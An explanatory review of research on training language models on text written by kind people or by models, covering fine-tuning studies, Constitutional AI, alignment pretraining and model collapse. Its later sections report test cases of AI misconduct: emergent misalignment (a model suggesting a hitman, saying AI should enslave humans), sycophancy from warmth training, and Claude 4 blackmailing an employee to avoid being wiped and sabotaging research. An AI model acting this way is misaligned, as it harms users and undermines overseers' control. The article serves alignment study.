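# Training AI on Conversations with Kind People or on Model-Written Text: Effects on Values, and Model Collapse

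## What the proposal is and how training data shapes a model

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. How a model responds to a plea for help, or to a request for something dangerous, depends heavily on what its developers trained it on. In the early years, people wrote nearly all of the training text, mostly for each other. Developers now also train on text that other models wrote. Some critics think an AI system would behave better if it learned from kind and ethical humans instead. Others worry that models lose quality and variety when they train repeatedly on model output, an effect researchers call model collapse.

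Human-written text is text that a person composed, paid or unpaid, and that no model drafted. Model-written text, or synthetic data, is text generated by a model that someone then uses to train the same model or another one. Some cases are less clear. *Raise It, Don't Cage It*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for wise people to raise AI as they would a child. It opens with a notice that the post is raw output from a language model and that only the idea came from the person who posted it. A developer who trained on that post would be training on model-written text, because a model composed the sentences even though a person supplied the idea.

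### The plainest version

Emin Temiz, a developer who posts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has argued for roughly this approach of finding people who care about others and training a model on what they say. Temiz concedes that identifying such people is the hard part, and suggests watching candidates for years to see whether their advice works for many others. Temiz thinks a council of curators should choose them, rather than a majority vote, because Temiz believes majorities are often wrong. Temiz describes the work as "mostly" subjective.

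*Curation is All You Need* (2025) describes a working version with several curators, more than 200 hand-picked people and about 8,000 social media users selected by an algorithm. It also shows how much the choice of people depends on the curators. The article calls fasting a miracle and questions whether a model that describes vaccines as safe and effective is itself safe, so a panel of physicians would have picked different people.

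*The AHA Indicator* describes a scoring method in which a model earns a point when its answer resembles that of a "ground truth" model and loses one when it differs. The indicator's author built some of the ground-truth models from the words of people chosen as caring. *Curation is All You Need* reports that about a month of further training moved one open model, Qwen 3, from roughly 0.1 to 0.5 on its author's alignment scale. This is decent evidence that training can pull a model's opinions towards those of chosen people, but not that the right people were chosen.

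Developers already sample some training sources more often than others. Alan Thompson (2021), a writer on AI, proposed giving very high weight to seven authors, including the Dalai Lama, Ralph Waldo Emerson and the self-help writer Wayne Dyer. Thompson estimated that their work came to about 4.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a tiny fraction of the trillions that a model can train on. Nine months later Thompson had changed position and wanted a model to know about everything, "from Nazi Germany to 4chan", before any finer training began.

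### How a model learns from text

A model learns language from examples of text rather than from a dictionary. As an excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026) explains, the model takes in huge amounts of text and slowly gets better at predicting the next word. Developers call this first and largest stage pre-training.

Given the words "The nurse held the old man's", a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the actual next word, "hand", gets probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 1.6 when *p* is 0.2 and about 0.2 when *p* is 0.8. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce this penalty, and repeats the process across the whole body of text. The result is a base model, which can only continue text. Because the penalty depends only on how well the model predicts each word, and not on whether the text is kind or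 cruel, a base model becomes able to produce both threats and words of comfort.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer might collect exchanges in which someone writes "I failed my exam" and the reply offers sympathy and a plan for the retake. After training on enough of these exchanges, the model tends to answer similar messages the same way. People can write a set like this by hand. Twenty people who each write ten question-and-answer pairs a day will have 6,000 after thirty days.

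Preference training uses judgements of a model's replies. For example, the model produces two replies to the exam message, one curt and one warm, and a rater picks the warm one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from many such choices to predict which replies raters prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce replies that score highly. Direct preference optimisation is a simpler method that trains the model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected replies, without the second model. Developers can also use a model as the rater.

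In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The teacher might write 50,000 replies to worried users, and a smaller model would train on them until it replied in much the same way. In the strict sense of the term, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to words it did not choose. *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* uses the term more loosely, for any training on the output of a model or person that copies their abilities. In that sense, pre-training on human writing is also distillation.

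### Raising a model like a child

The more ambitious versions of the proposal would include kindness from the start of training. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that engineers build a "child machine" and educate it rather than program an adult mind. Turing already expected that the teacher might not understand what was going on inside the pupil.

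Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, apply this to language models. They argue that a model now acquires its skills and habits of reasoning in pre-training, from text by a mix of authors, and that developers add values only afterwards. Those values are easily lost. Users can get around a model's restrictions with a cunning prompt (a "jailbreak"), and fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can undo them by accident. Aydin and colleagues would rewrite the pre-training text itself as the experience of a single "I". Instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick*, the model would get an account of someone sitting down to read it. Instead of an encyclopedia entry on forestry, it would get a conversation with a kind grandfather who explains how to manage a forest and includes lessons about stewardship. The material would get harder as training went on, starting with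 definitions of honesty, moving to cases of corruption, and ending with ethical dilemmas in medicine and law. They hope that skills and values learned together will be hard to separate.

Aydin and colleagues ran no experiment and offer their scheme as something to think about. It is the best-developed plan for giving AI a kind upbringing, and it would involve training on model-written text. A pre-training set runs to terabytes or more, far beyond what people could write to order, so existing models would do the rewriting. The student model would get all of its training text from a teacher model, and with it the values that the teacher picked up in its own later training.

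The analogy with parenting is incomplete because children and language models respond to kindness differently. Kind parents tend to produce kind children because human infants evolved to respond to affection, fairness and scolding. A kitten raised with the same affection doesn't learn manners. In pre-training, a language model's only built-in response to its surroundings is to get better at predicting them, so being treated kindly would not make it grateful. If it learns to write kindly, it does so by imitating kind replies in its training text, so the content of that text matters more than any warmth in the training process.

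In *An Excerpt from Raising AI*, De Kai, a pioneer of machine translation, describes ordinary users as guardians and role models for systems that mimic them. Georgetown University's *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges Humans to ‘Parent’ Artificial Intelligence Responsibly* quotes De Kai's advice to click on stories from contrasting perspectives and to share respectful discussions instead of insults. This advice fits recommendation feeds, which learn from clicks, better than chatbots. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a critique of De Kai's book, objects that the engineers who train a model are its early parents, while users are more like the neighbourhood, which influences a child but doesn't have a parent's responsibility. De Kai partly agrees about the future, and told the Georgetown audience that AIs in the labs will do most of the parenting of later generations of AI.

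Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has brought the idea of caring AI to its widest audience. In August 2025, Hinton called for AI with "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). Hinton argued that a baby's control over its mother is the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. A year later, Hinton complained that developers had built nothing of the kind. "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," Hinton said of current systems in an interview quoted in Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026). By October 2026, Hinton also doubted whether AI would keep caring about people once it could rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*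 (2026). These remarks do not explain how to train such AI. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* records Hinton's call for international institutes to research how to train benevolent AI, which suggests that Hinton does not think anyone knows how yet.

### The case against human text

Some writers think the human text that the proposal relies on is the source of the problem. *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* argues that natural selection shaped people to look after themselves and their relatives, so human cooperation nearly always depends on mutual benefit. An employer and employee, for example, act as though they have each other's interests at heart until the employee resigns or is laid off. A model that learns to predict human text learns all of this, including deceit, laziness, greed and the pursuit of power. The closest human example of the selfless care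 we would want from a very capable AI is a grandmother's love, and there is little of that on the web. The essay proposes adding model-written text, perhaps a trillion tokens of it, showing AI systems that want only what is good for people.

*A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* goes further and proposes training only on synthetic text. It argues against relying on later correction by citing a mathematical result: if a model can still produce a behaviour at all, a suitable prompt can make that behaviour likely, and further training only makes the required prompt longer. The paper therefore argues that it would be better if the model never learned to act badly in its own role. If every character in the training text had the same single motive, a model trained on it would not know how to portray any other.

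According to the essay, however, a model trained only on text about saints would not understand the people it was supposed to serve, and might react badly to meeting them. The proposed text therefore includes both humans and AIs. It portrays humans realistically, including a starving man who goes out at night with a carving knife to rob a stranger. The AIs always act for the good of humanity. Markers set off their passages, and an AI narrator comments on each instance of human wrongdoing. When the finished model runs, software would keep it in the AI role.

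This objection to training on kind people is weaker than it first seems, because a model learns from the text, whatever the character of the person who wrote it. Selfish people write generous letters, and a model trained on those letters learns generosity. *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard* itself acknowledges that human text gives a model a deep understanding of human values. The objection is stronger when it concerns quantity, since a few million tokens of kindness will not outweigh the trillions of other tokens in pre-training, though they might matter a great deal in fine-tuning. The synthetic plan also depends on human text. Whatever model writes the trillion tokens learned what good conduct looks like from people, so its virtuous characters will carry human ideas of virtue, along with the model's mistakes about them.

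### Four roles for a kind person

"Learning from kind people" can mean four different arrangements, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the rest.

A kind person can write the text, as Temiz and Thompson intended, in which case the model learns to reproduce that person's own words.

The person can instead talk with the model. This is closer to how people usually picture raising a child, but it shapes the model less directly. When developers fine-tune on conversations, they commonly train the model to predict only the assistant's replies, with the user's messages as context. A user's patience and courtesy then affect the model only through the replies they elicit, and only if someone later trains on those replies.

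When the person rates answers, the model does not imitate their writing. It learns what they approve of, which may differ from how they behave. For example, a kind rater may well reward flattery.

Lastly, the person can write the principles. In Constitutional AI, as Drechsler and Plump summarise it, developers give a model a written list of principles, which it uses to criticise and revise its answers and to judge between them. Drechsler and Plump propose principles that a program can check. Each principle would have a rank, and the program would compare possible actions on the highest-ranked principle first, then work down. Protecting life ranks above truthfulness, so if an attacker asks where someone is, the program selects a lie but still records it as a violation. The check depends on actions being labelled correctly, so it will pass emotional pressure that the system fails to recognise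 as manipulation.

A developer can replace the person with a model in any of these roles and keep people in the others. In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model does much of the writing and rating, so the values in the model-written training text come indirectly from the people who wrote the principles.

### Two separate claims

Temiz holds that each synthetic dataset makes a model somewhat less aligned with humans, and warns that further rounds of models and synthetic text could "derail the whole thing". This argument combines a claim about values with a claim about degradation. The first is that a model trained on the words of good people will treat people better than one trained on the words of other models. The second is that models trained on model output, generation after generation, lose accuracy and variety.

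Model collapse and bad values can each occur without the other. A model fine-tuned once on kind, well-judged replies from another model may behave very well, and it has not gone through the repeated generations of training that could erode its variety. If ten generations of models each train only on the previous one's output, the last may have lost rare words and unusual facts but still be perfectly polite. A model trained on an abusive forum, with no synthetic text, will have all the variety of its source and will write abuse.

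## Experiments that vary the values expressed in the training text

The proposal to train AI on the words of kind people assumes that changing what a text expresses changes how a model trained on it behaves. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning copies of one model on texts with different values or tones and comparing how the copies behave. These experiments are weaker evidence about who should write the text, because models wrote much of the text used in them.

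### Eighty answers written to a set of values

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes an early test at OpenAI on GPT-3, a base model that could produce racist or dangerous text. The researchers chose eight sensitive topics and wrote a short position on each. Their position on abuse, for example, was that the model should oppose violence and encourage people at risk to seek help. They then wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten covered sensitive topics on which the model had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" A professional writer wrote the answers, which ran from 40 to 340 words. The researchers outlined the answers to the ten sensitive questions, then checked the other answers and edited them where necessary.

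They fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). To rule out the possibility that any well-written text would help, they also fine-tuned control versions on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, matched for length but chosen without regard to values.

An automatic scorer estimated how likely a reader was to find each model's answers toxic. The models trained on the 80 answers scored lower than the base models, with the control models in between, and the largest model improved the most. Human raters, who did not know which model wrote each answer, judged from 1 to 5 how well it matched the written position. For the largest model, the average rating rose from 2.86 to 3.93 on abuse and from 3.20 to 4.56 on health. Its scores on most tests of arithmetic, trivia and language stayed within about a percentage point of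 the base model's.

A score near 4 did not rule out bad advice. One test question was written as if by a child whose teacher was molesting them. The base model replied with mysticism that excused the teacher. The fine-tuned model called the abuse grooming and suggested telling the police or a friend's parent, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice.

Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart among the 80 in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the model was drawing on pre-training text that already expressed the right attitudes, and that the new examples determined which attitudes it used. If so, fine-tuning on a small amount of text from well-chosen people could have a large effect.

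The Wikipedia passages used as the control give a model no practice in answering questions, so some of the improvement may have come simply from learning to answer directly. Eighty competent answers that expressed no particular values would have been a better control.

Solaiman and Dennison say that their method could in theory support nearly any position. Their own position on health opposes alternative medicine as a substitute for treatment, but the curators who called fasting a miracle could use the same method to train a model that gives the opposite advice.

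### Considerate replies to troubling remarks

*ProsocialDialog* (2022) describes a much larger collection of 58,137 English conversations in which one speaker says something offensive, dangerous or unethical and the other responds with consideration. GPT-3 drafted the troubling remarks, which spared people from having to invent them. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, revised those remarks and wrote the considerate replies. The replies draw on social rules of thumb. For example, a reply to someone planning to cheat in an exam might draw on the rule that cheating is unfair to other students.

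A chatbot trained on these conversations gave more socially acceptable responses than other systems of its time, including in kinds of conversation that the dataset did not cover. This is encouraging for training on kind text written by people, but the other systems differed in more than who wrote their training text, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much the human authorship helped.

Rules of thumb also vary between societies. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build programs that label a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. The organizers gave teams ProsocialDialog and two similar datasets, translated into several languages, to develop their programs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best entry scored 0.96 on general safety across languages. On cases that depended on local customs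 and laws, no team beat a baseline program that scored 0.51. Translating considerate replies apparently doesn't make them fit another culture's idea of consideration.

### Bad examples that spread

Experiments with bad examples provide the most striking evidence that a narrow set of examples can change a model's general conduct. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. The work first appeared in February 2025, and Nature published its latest version in January 2026.

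The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also changed in ways unrelated to programming. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to eight open questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

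Their controls help to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example for a lesson on security. The assistant is helping the user in those conversations, but in the original data it quietly harms someone who trusted it. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers affects the model, as well as their content. This is relevant to anyone collecting the words of kind people, because it suggests that a model can learn an attitude that the text never states.

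*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends the result to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect advice, even when the errors were subtle, but not after training on correct advice in the same fields. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the affected models that they associate with a "toxic persona". Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Betley and colleagues note in their review of this work that, in mixed datasets, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. A few unkind messages in an otherwise good dataset may therefore do little harm of this kind.

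Nearly all of this bad text came from models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports a test of incorrect answers written by people, which produced broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Betley and colleagues therefore treat the effect of human-written data as an open question. We can't yet assume that a spiteful person's writing affects a model as strongly as a model's imitation of spite, or that a kind person's writing affects it more than a model's imitation of kindness.

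Researchers also disagree about why the training generalises so broadly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the question unresolved and cites evidence that different datasets produce different kinds of misalignment. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to make harmful recommendations.

### Whether good examples spread too

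One explanation of emergent misalignment is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, and fine-tuning selects one. A programmer who hides flaws in a client's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so a model that learns to write like that programmer also takes on the character's other traits. By the same reasoning, a few hundred examples of someone behaving well in one area should make a model behave better in others.

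The experiments with GPT-4o could not show an improvement from training on secure code or good advice, because the original model already gave no misaligned answers to the test questions.

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained Mistral 7B, a small base model, to be helpful without regard for safety. More than 90% of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and half were good responses to one kind of harmful request, involving either harassment or illegal acts. A larger model wrote the good responses using the Constitutional AI method. The four constitutions were based on consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology (following moral duties), virtue ethics, and obedience to humans.

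All the narrowly trained models became much safer in general, with the share of harmful responses falling by at least about 56 percentage points. The models also improved on subjects that the researchers had deliberately filtered out, such as weapons in the harassment set. When the researchers used safety examples from every category, the virtue constitution produced the safest model and the obedience constitution produced the least safe. Training an AI to defer to people may therefore not have the same effect as training it to care about them.

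A general habit of refusing could explain much of the gain, because a model that declines every harmful request gets a perfect safety score whatever its values. But a further test suggests that the models also absorbed some of the reasoning behind the refusals. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics, a subject the fine-tuning examples did not directly cover. The model trained on consequentialist responses agreed more with consequentialist statements, and the one trained on deontological responses agreed more with deontological statements.

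This is good evidence that training on good examples from a narrow domain can improve behavior more broadly, at least in one small model that had a lot of room to improve. It also shows that the examples don't have to come from people. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has tried a related approach with a dataset of ethical advice.

### Warmer replies and more mistakes

A kind tone is easier to copy than good judgement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what happens when training changes only the tone. They took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from logs donated by ChatGPT users. They had GPT-4o reword each reply to sound warmer and instructed it to preserve the meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the results: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

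The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, and warmth training added an average of 7.4 percentage points on plain questions. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points.) When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points.

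The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and say they think it is London. Both the original and the warm models did worse on these questions, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher. Affirming a user's beliefs whether or not they are true is called sycophancy, and it led OpenAI to reverse an update to ChatGPT.

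Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls:

- **General ability.** Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one of them. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points.
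- **Cold rewrites.** The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a blunt, neutral style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- **Instructions instead of training.** Telling a model to be warm, without any fine-tuning, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

The cold rewrites are the most informative control. The first version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (July 2025) used them with only two models, and a later version added GPT-4o. The warm and cold texts came from the same source and were both written by a model, so neither fine-tuning nor model authorship can by itself explain why only the warm models got so much worse.

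A person can sound kind without being kind. The researchers scored a text's warmth by how much more likely it was to follow phrases such as "My friend said" than phrases such as "The stranger said". A doctor who gently explains that a treatment has failed may score no higher on this measure than one who pretends it is working. GPT-4o may also have added reassurance to the warm replies, although the researchers compared a random sample of 50 with the originals.

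Training on human-written text might not avoid the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the link between warmth and inaccuracy from people, who often tell white lies to spare each other's feelings. Messages from kind people would probably contain many such lies. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, but have not tested this. It seems more promising than collecting whatever kind people happen to say, because good therapists have practice telling people things they don't want to hear.

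### Training for one value at a time

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) object that the warmth study's use of GPT-4o to reword text could also pass on GPT-4o's own values. They instead used existing preference datasets of paired replies, which only partly solves the problem because models wrote most of those replies too.

The researchers studied 15 values, including empathy, honesty, humour and privacy, along with deception and violence for comparison. A labelling model listed the values expressed in each reply. To train for honesty, for example, the researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one reply expressed it and marked that reply as preferred, even if the original rater had chosen the other. They then applied direct preference optimisation to eight openly available models, some base models and some already trained as assistants.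 For the main tests, they also instructed each model to express the value it had been trained on.

Models trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused more of a standard set of 500 harmful requests than the original models did, although the training examples did not come only from safety datasets. Models trained for deception or violence refused fewer, and those trained for creativity refused fewer still, so training for a value that sounds harmless can make a model less safe.

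Training for each of the 15 values, even deception, made the models' language more empathetic and validating. The models also sounded more human in other ways. For example, those trained for humour were more likely to claim to have a body. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, much as in the warmth study. Arora and colleagues describe the models as more sycophantic, but they measured validating language and did not test whether the models agreed with users' mistakes.

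In models that were already assistants, most of the change came from the instruction rather than the training, which weakens these results as evidence about training text. The assistant version of Mistral expressed the intended value in 2.8% of its answers before any intervention, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the instruction alone, and 48.8% with both. Training alone had a larger effect on the base version, raising the figure from 1.6% to 10.5%. The empathy data was also doubtful. When people checked a sample of the replies labelled as empathetic, they confirmed the label only 38% of the time, possibly because they expect some empathy from any chatbot and don't count it.

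### Tone, values and conduct

Changing what a training text expresses changes how a model behaves, but it can also affect behavior that the developer did not mean to change. Training GPT-4o on insecure code altered the opinions it expressed, although the code had no unkind tone and stated no opinions. Models trained on text rewritten to be warmer got more facts wrong, even though the rewrites were supposed to leave the facts unchanged.

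A developer who wants a kind model should therefore choose examples by what the writer does for the other person, and treat a gentle manner as secondary. A friendly message that tells a worried parent to ignore a dangerous symptom should be rejected in favor of a plain one that tells them to call an ambulance. The developer should also test the finished model on subjects the examples did not cover, including in conversations where the user is upset and mistaken.

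Most of these experiments measured models' behavior through short answers to test questions, and Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. The experiments also don't show whether it matters if people or a model wrote the training text, because none of them trained two copies of a model on equally good advice, one on advice written by people and the other on advice written by a model.

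## Experiments that teach values with model-written text

Developers have trained models on model-written examples of good conduct since at least 2022, mainly because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. In most cases the models behaved better on the tests their developers chose, which suggests that good values do not have to come from conversations with kind people. Researchers disagree about how far the improvement extends and how long it lasts.

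### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They began with a model that people had trained only to be helpful, so it would help with almost any request. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then used a fixed instruction to have the model list the ways its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. They next instructed it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the idea and warned of legal trouble.

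The researchers wrote 16 pairs of instructions like these, which they called principles. Each answer went through four rounds of critique and revision, each using a randomly chosen principle. They then fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model estimated how likely each was to be better under a given principle. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge model applied this principle using what it had learned in training, without input from a real person of that kind. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on 182,831 of these judgements and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, then used it to score the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning.

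Crowdworkers compared the new assistant with an older one trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm. They found the new assistant less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections, while the older one often gave a canned refusal. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, while the people whose judgements trained the older assistant had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion.

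The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the first drafts, so the model could fix a fault without diagnosing it correctly. Too much training led the model to add stock reassurance to answers, whatever the question. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, an overtrained model said no, but it also told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

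### The same method on a small model

Anthropic's model had 52 billion parameters. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang used direct preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning, and GPT-4o as the judge. After the model was trained on 10,000 revised conversations and 5,000 preference pairs, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. Its score on a general test of conversation also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn of each conversation.

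Some of the small model's answers also ended in a loop of offering further help and wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the revised answers used for training, many of which ended in repeated emojis. The model had apparently learned the repetition and applied it to whole sentences.

The experiment shows that one batch of model-written text can improve a model's conduct and damage its prose at the same time. It doesn't support Zhang's conclusions well, which are that the damage is model collapse and that only larger models can improve themselves in this way. Model collapse usually means damage that builds up over generations, but this was a single round with a flaw that a simple filter could have removed. The claim about larger models is weak because Zhang trained only one size of model.

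### Documents about well-behaved AI

Constitutional AI teaches through example answers, while synthetic document training uses model-written articles, stories and essays that resemble ordinary pre-training text. The idea is that human writing contains many accounts of AI turning against people, and a model told it is an AI assistant may behave like the AI in those accounts.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% model-written documents, which described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one version and badly for the other. These documents were written as news articles, research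 papers, textbook chapters and film summaries, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with a choice between a good action and a bad one. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. About two thirds of the situations came from articles and podcasts on AI safety, and the added documents covered these situations. The rest came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents about them. The table gives the share of answers in which each model chose the bad action.

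| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Situations not covered | Covered situations, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The later training was fine-tuning on about two million conversations, then preference training. For the results in the last column, the models also received an instruction describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

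Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and it lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Surprisingly, after later training, the model that had learned from documents about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did. This may be because a model with a clearer representation of bad conduct is easier to train away from it.

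The main objection is that the documents closely resembled the test. Even the test situations that the documents did not cover had the same two-option format and involved similar dangers, such as deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues also tried longer fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it did much worse. They acknowledge that the documents may have worked so well mainly because they resembled the test. The documents barely affected broad personality measures such as agreeableness, and they did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

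OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, adds to this doubt. Midtraining is training on documents between pre-training and fine-tuning. Researchers took a model similar to o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model, and trained one copy on the documents about well-behaved AI and another on those about badly behaved AI. They then trained both copies, and a third that had skipped midtraining, to reason about mathematics and code. On the original two-option questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, but by less. In most tests of ordinary conversation, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the one trained on neither. In tests where the models acted on their own with software tools, all three averaged about the same.

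This is strong evidence that these particular documents have a narrow effect. But OpenAI left out safety training to isolate their effect, so the experiment could not show whether the documents make safety training work better. It also used only about 340 million tokens of them.

The best time to add such text is also unclear. Tice and colleagues found that adding it in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding it throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found an advantage to starting early. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on pre-training documents with added first-person reflections based on a constitution. These models followed the constitution and resisted jailbreaks better than models trained without the reflections. When the reflections came only at the end of pre-training, the models followed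 the constitution less closely and their priorities among values did not change. The early-start approach is close to the "model raising" that Aydin and colleagues proposed, and Roland Aydin is also an author of this paper.

### Teaching Claude the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed account from a major developer, examines a failure in Anthropic's own models. In one fictional test, a model that handles a company's email learns that it is about to be wiped and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to reveal the affair. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools, and the paper traces the failure to this gap. The researchers suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story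 and acts as an AI in such a story would. In one of the tests, Claude misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name.

The researchers first tried training on correct behavior. They had Claude generate scenarios similar to the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on these transcripts reduced the average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

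They then generated new responses with an extra instruction to oppose deception, acknowledge uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training the model on these responses, which now tended to discuss the ethics of the situation as well as make the right choice. The rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much text. The results were similar when every dataset had the same number of transcripts. This is good evidence that discussing the ethics mattered, although the instruction may also have improved the responses in other ways.

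Training on scenarios so similar to the test could fix the symptom but not the underlying problem. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a different dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated responses to cyberattacks. The assistant declines to name a figure, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests allowing quick automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

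The dataset came from a six-step process:

1. Split the constitution into sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Generate an answer, with an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it more closely.

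Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1%, as did training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of conduct. Leaving out step 4 raised the rate only to 2%, but leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, close to the original model's 22%. Advice written with an instruction to follow the constitution therefore had little effect unless Claude also revised it against the text.

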